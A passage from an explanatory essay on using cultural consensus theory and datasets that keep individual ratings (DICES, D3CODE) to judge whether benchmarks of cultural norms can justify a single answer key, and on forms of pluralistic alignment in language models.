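- people answer independently, so they agree only because they know the same answers or happen to guess alike
- the questions are equally hard, so each person has the same chance of knowing any of them

This chance is the person's competence, D. On a yes-or-no question, two people with competences D₁ and D₂ give the same answer with probability D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) ÷ 2. If their competences are 0.8 and 0.5, their answers match 70% of the time. From the 70% alone, a researcher can calculate the product of the two competences, 0.4. With three or more people, there are enough pairs to estimate each person's competence separately.

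The method then weights people's answers by competence. If someone with a competence of 0.8 says yes and someone with 0.2 says no, the probability that the correct answer is yes is 86%.

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. Without the answer key, the method recovered 39 of the answers. The exception was a false statement that an actor called Burton played Spartacus, which most of the students believed.

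### The eigenvalue test

To check the assumption that there is only one set of answers, researchers correlate each pair of respondents' answers and arrange the correlations in a table. The table's eigenvalues measure how much of the agreement each independent pattern explains. One shared culture should produce one large eigenvalue and several small ones.

If six respondents all correlate with one another at 0.6, the first eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4, and each of the others is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If they instead form two blocs of three, with correlations of 0.6 inside a bloc and 0.1 between blocs, each bloc alone has a first eigenvalue of 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2. The correlations between blocs add 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 to one of these and subtract 0.3 from the other, so the two largest eigenvalues are 2.5 and 1.9.

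| | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six agree equally | 4 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Two blocs of three | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Romney and colleagues required the first eigenvalue to be "several times" the second, and no respondent to have a negative loading on the first factor. Later researchers set the minimum ratio at 3 to 1 as a rule of thumb. The six respondents pass in the first case but fail in the second, where it is doubtful that they share one culture.

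The method can show that writers are wrong about a culture. Many anthropologists had described a shared Latin American belief that some diseases need "hot" remedies and others "cold" ones. Susan Weller asked 24 people in a Guatemalan town to classify 27 diseases. When they judged which diseases were contagious, the first pattern in their answers explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%, so they clearly shared a set of answers. For hot and cold remedies, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of 23 people had negative scores. A benchmark built from the anthropologists' descriptions could have included a reference answer for every disease, even though the townspeople had no common view about the remedies.

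However, the 3-to-1 rule is only a rough guide and can be wrong in both directions. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) reports ratios of 2.76 and 2.62 for two groups answering questions about state capitals. Both ratios fall short of 3 to 1, even though each question has a single right answer.

A group can also pass while containing a distinct minority. If 100 people form blocs of 75 and 25, with the same correlations as before, the ratio is 3.1 and the group passes, even though a quarter of its members share a different set of answers. With blocs of 90 and 10, the ratio is 8.8. The test could therefore miss the distinct norms of a diaspora that makes up a tenth of a national sample, unless researchers analyse the diaspora separately.

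Passing also doesn't mean that people agree much. If the answers of any two people in a group of 100 correlate at only 0.1, and there are enough questions to measure this accurately, the ratio is 12. Two people in this group would give the same answer to a yes-or-no question about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if they guessed. Romney and colleagues warn that the assumptions probably fail when correlations average much below 0.3.

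The theory's idea of competence is a deeper problem for norms, because it treats people who disagree with the consensus as knowing less. That is reasonable for the names of plants, but someone who lets guests keep their shoes on may know that most of the neighbours don't. Romney and colleagues say that such "preference" data need other kinds of models. The method may still be safe for questions about what most people in the community approve of, since someone can be wrong about that.

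Cultural consensus theory is best used to decide whether a single answer key is justified, not to score models against divided opinion. If the test finds two groups with different answers, a benchmark builder can keep a separate answer key for each. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) extends a version of the theory that allows several keys in one population.

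### Applying the theory to models

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor used cultural consensus theory to compare models with World Values Survey respondents on 146 questions in 12 domains, such as religion and corruption. They chose five countries with little ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five with more (the United States, Mexico, Malaysia, Colombia and Peru). They asked ten models to answer as someone from each country, using six versions of the prompt. This gave 60 sets of answers per country, which they analysed as if each came from a different person.

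Consistency is the share of questions on which the models' consensus answer, rounded to a whole number, equals the people's. A second measure is how much more of the variation the first pattern explains among the models than among the people, so a positive number means that the models agree with each other more than people do.

| Domain | Consistency, less diverse countries | Consistency, more diverse countries | Extra agreement among models, less diverse | Extra agreement among models, more diverse |
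|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 0.88 | 0.80 | +12 points | +23 points |
| Religious values | 0.80 | 1.00 | +18 | +17 |
| Science and technology | 0.48 | 0.36 | +15 | +20 |
| Economic values | 0.32 | 0.28 | +8 | +14 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.36 | 0.44 | −31 | −3 |

Pothugunta and Lalor distinguish three ways in which models fail. On corruption and religion, models reproduce the consensus among people but make it look stronger than it is (consensus inflation). On science and the economy, models give similar answers to each other, but these mostly differ from people's answers (a heterogeneity gap). On well-being in the less diverse countries, the consensus among models is less clear than the one among people (a consensus gap).

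The differences between domains are based on few questions. The corruption domain has five, so across five countries a consistency of 0.88 means 22 matches out of 25. It is also harder for two rounded averages to match on the science questions, which have ten possible answers, than on the corruption questions, which have four.

The well-being questions ask how often the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine, cash or shelter, or felt unsafe at home, in the past year, so they don't measure values. Most of the less diverse countries in the study are rich, and people there presumably agree because most of them answer "never". Well-being was the only domain in which the gap between models and people differed clearly between the more and less diverse countries, and the cause may well be wealth rather than ethnic diversity.

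### Whether 60 rows are a population

Treating each combination of model and prompt as a person creates a bigger problem. Unlike survey respondents, who are a sample of a country's people, the ten models aren't a sample of any population. Five belong to the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, so half the combinations involve closely related models. Each model also answers six times, at a setting that removes nearly all randomness. The theory assumes that people answer independently, and these answers clearly aren't independent.

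Most of the prompts ask how someone from the country would answer, which a model can interpret as a request for the typical answer. If researchers asked 60 experts on Greece for the typical Greek answer and every expert was right, all 60 would give the same answer. This study's measures would then show perfect consistency and consensus inflation, meaning far more agreement than among ordinary Greeks. This pattern is a fault only if the models were meant to simulate 60 different Greeks. The homogenization rate also penalises good guesses about the typical person.

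The competence scores have the same limitation. Some models scored higher than the average person, but as Pothugunta and Lalor point out, this means only that the models' answers were closer to the majority's. If people split 60–40 on every question, a model that always gave the majority answer would get the highest competence score.

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) applies the eigenvalue test to four invented characters per country, all played by one model. The characters judged 310 moral dilemmas for each of 20 countries. With one small Qwen model, the median ratio was 23, and on average the four characters were unanimous on 91% of the dilemmas. The paper presents the high ratio as evidence of a coherent consensus among them. But answers from one model will agree with each other whether or not they resemble those of anyone in the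 country, so the test needs answers from real people to provide evidence about a culture.

It would be better to have one model answer many times as different individuals from the same country, then compare the spread of its answers with the spread among respondents. Researchers could also ask the model what share of people would choose each answer.

### Datasets that keep each person's judgement

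All these methods require a record of who gave which answer, but many datasets include only the majority label. Two collections from Google Research and its collaborators keep the individual judgements, though they cover offensive or unsafe language rather than etiquette.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains people's ratings of conversations in which someone tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. One part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from people in India and the United States. The other has 350 conversations, all rated by the same 123 Americans. The researchers excluded 19 of these raters for careless work. If 60% of the remaining 104 give the same answer about a conversation, the margin of error on that share is about 9 percentage points.

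An in-house safety expert and the majority of the raters disagreed on 34% of the 350 conversations in the dataset. In nearly all these cases, the expert judged the conversation unsafe and the majority judged it safe. If a benchmark stored only one of these answers, the choice would determine whether a cautious model ranked above a permissive one.

Because the ratings are public, other researchers can repeatedly draw five raters at random and see how often the majority verdict changes. They can also test whether models predict the full distribution of ratings, as *SimBench* (2025) does with the 990 conversations.

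The raw shares don't represent Americans in general, because Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of raters from four ethnic groups and three age groups to make the groups easier to compare. They also removed people who gave every conversation the same label. Most of these people were probably clicking through the task, but the filter would also have removed anyone who sincerely found all the conversations harmless. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

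*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covered more places with fewer raters per item. Its 4,309 raters, from 21 countries in eight regions, judged how offensive 4,554 English social media comments were. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement was 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and 0.09 to 0.11 with people from other regions. Coming from the same region was therefore a poor predictor of whether two people would agree.

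Agreement was low partly because of the choice of comments. Half were ones that earlier raters had tended to disagree about, and another 40% mentioned religion, gender or sexual orientation. Agreement on ordinary comments would be higher. Grouping people by moral values instead of region gave agreement within groups of between 0.07 and 0.18, so some of these groups were more uniform than any region and others less.

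Each comment has at least three raters per region, but three is too few to show how opinion within a region splits. Davani and colleagues give three examples of comments that raters in four regions found offensive and raters in four others did not, including one about transgender athletes. Suppose that 60% of people in every region find a comment offensive. With three raters per region, the majority verdicts of any two regions would differ 46% of the time, and the eight regions would split four to four about 19% of the time. Among thousands of comments, many such splits would occur even if opinion were the same in every region. The dataset is therefore more reliable for finding patterns across comments than for showing what people in a region think of a single comment.

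D3CODE also let people answer that they didn't understand a comment. A distribution should count these answers separately, because failing to understand a comment is different from disagreeing about it. North Americans, Western Europeans and people in Oceania chose this option about 6% of the time, and people in sub-Saharan Africa about 2%. Many of the people who chose it most often live in English-speaking countries, so these rates may reflect willingness to admit confusion as much as command of English.

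### Predicting, sampling and telling

Once a builder has the distribution of people's answers, they still have to decide what a good model should do with it. If about 60% of people would say yes, the model could report that figure, answer yes in 60% of runs and no in the rest, or tell the user that people disagree. These are separate abilities, so a model might estimate the split correctly when asked for percentages, yet say yes every time when asked the question directly.

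*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can respect a range of values. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that the public considers acceptable. A steerably pluralistic model answers from whatever perspective the prompt specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population does.

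A model with distributional pluralism samples its answers in the same proportions as a population gives them. This suits simulations, such as trying out a questionnaire on artificial respondents before paying real ones. Sorensen and colleagues point out that such a model will also repeat harmful opinions as often as the population holds them, and that a general chatbot has no obvious population to match. They present evidence that the usual training of chatbots makes models worse at matching a population's answers.

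Sampling is a bad idea when the user wants advice. Suppose 60% of hosts want guests to take off their shoes. A model that advises taking them off in 60% of conversations and keeping them on in the rest matches the host's wishes 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A model that always advises taking them off matches the host's wishes 60% of the time. A user who asked the first model twice might also get two different answers.

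Predicting the distribution is more useful to a researcher or an official who wants to know how divided a country is. It is also the easiest ability to test, because one reply contains the whole estimate and researchers can check it against a survey. Daryani and colleagues found that models already predict distributions quite well for broad values. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* trains models specifically for the task. None of the three definitions quite covers this ability, because a model that answers "about 60%" gives the same reply every time.

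A dinner guest needs the model to say that people disagree, and preferably to suggest looking at what the host is wearing. Telling the user about the disagreement is called Overton pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument that ordinary chatbot training is compatible with Overton pluralism, since long replies typically include more than one perspective. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a small model specifically to include multiple perspectives.

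Presenting several answers can create false balance. If 95% of hosts want shoes off, a reply that "some people prefer one and some the other" is true but will mislead the guest. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it, which doesn't specify whether 5% is enough. They suggest stating how much support each answer has, so the model would have to predict that support as well as describe the answers.

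The tests for this are still crude. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) has a model classify replies as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". That detects whether a reply mentions both sides, but a reply that describes people as evenly divided would pass even if the survey split was 95–5. A stricter grader could check whether words such as "most" and "a few" fit the survey's figures.

Steerable pluralism applies when the user says whose norms matter, as in "my host is Danish" or "my grandmother is strict about this". Naming a country only replaces one distribution of opinion with another, because Danes disagree too, and Durmus and colleagues' Russian example shows how far a model's answers can be from the real distribution. The remark about the grandmother, however, settles the question for her home, and a model that went on to explain that opinion is divided would be ignoring the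 one person whose view counts.
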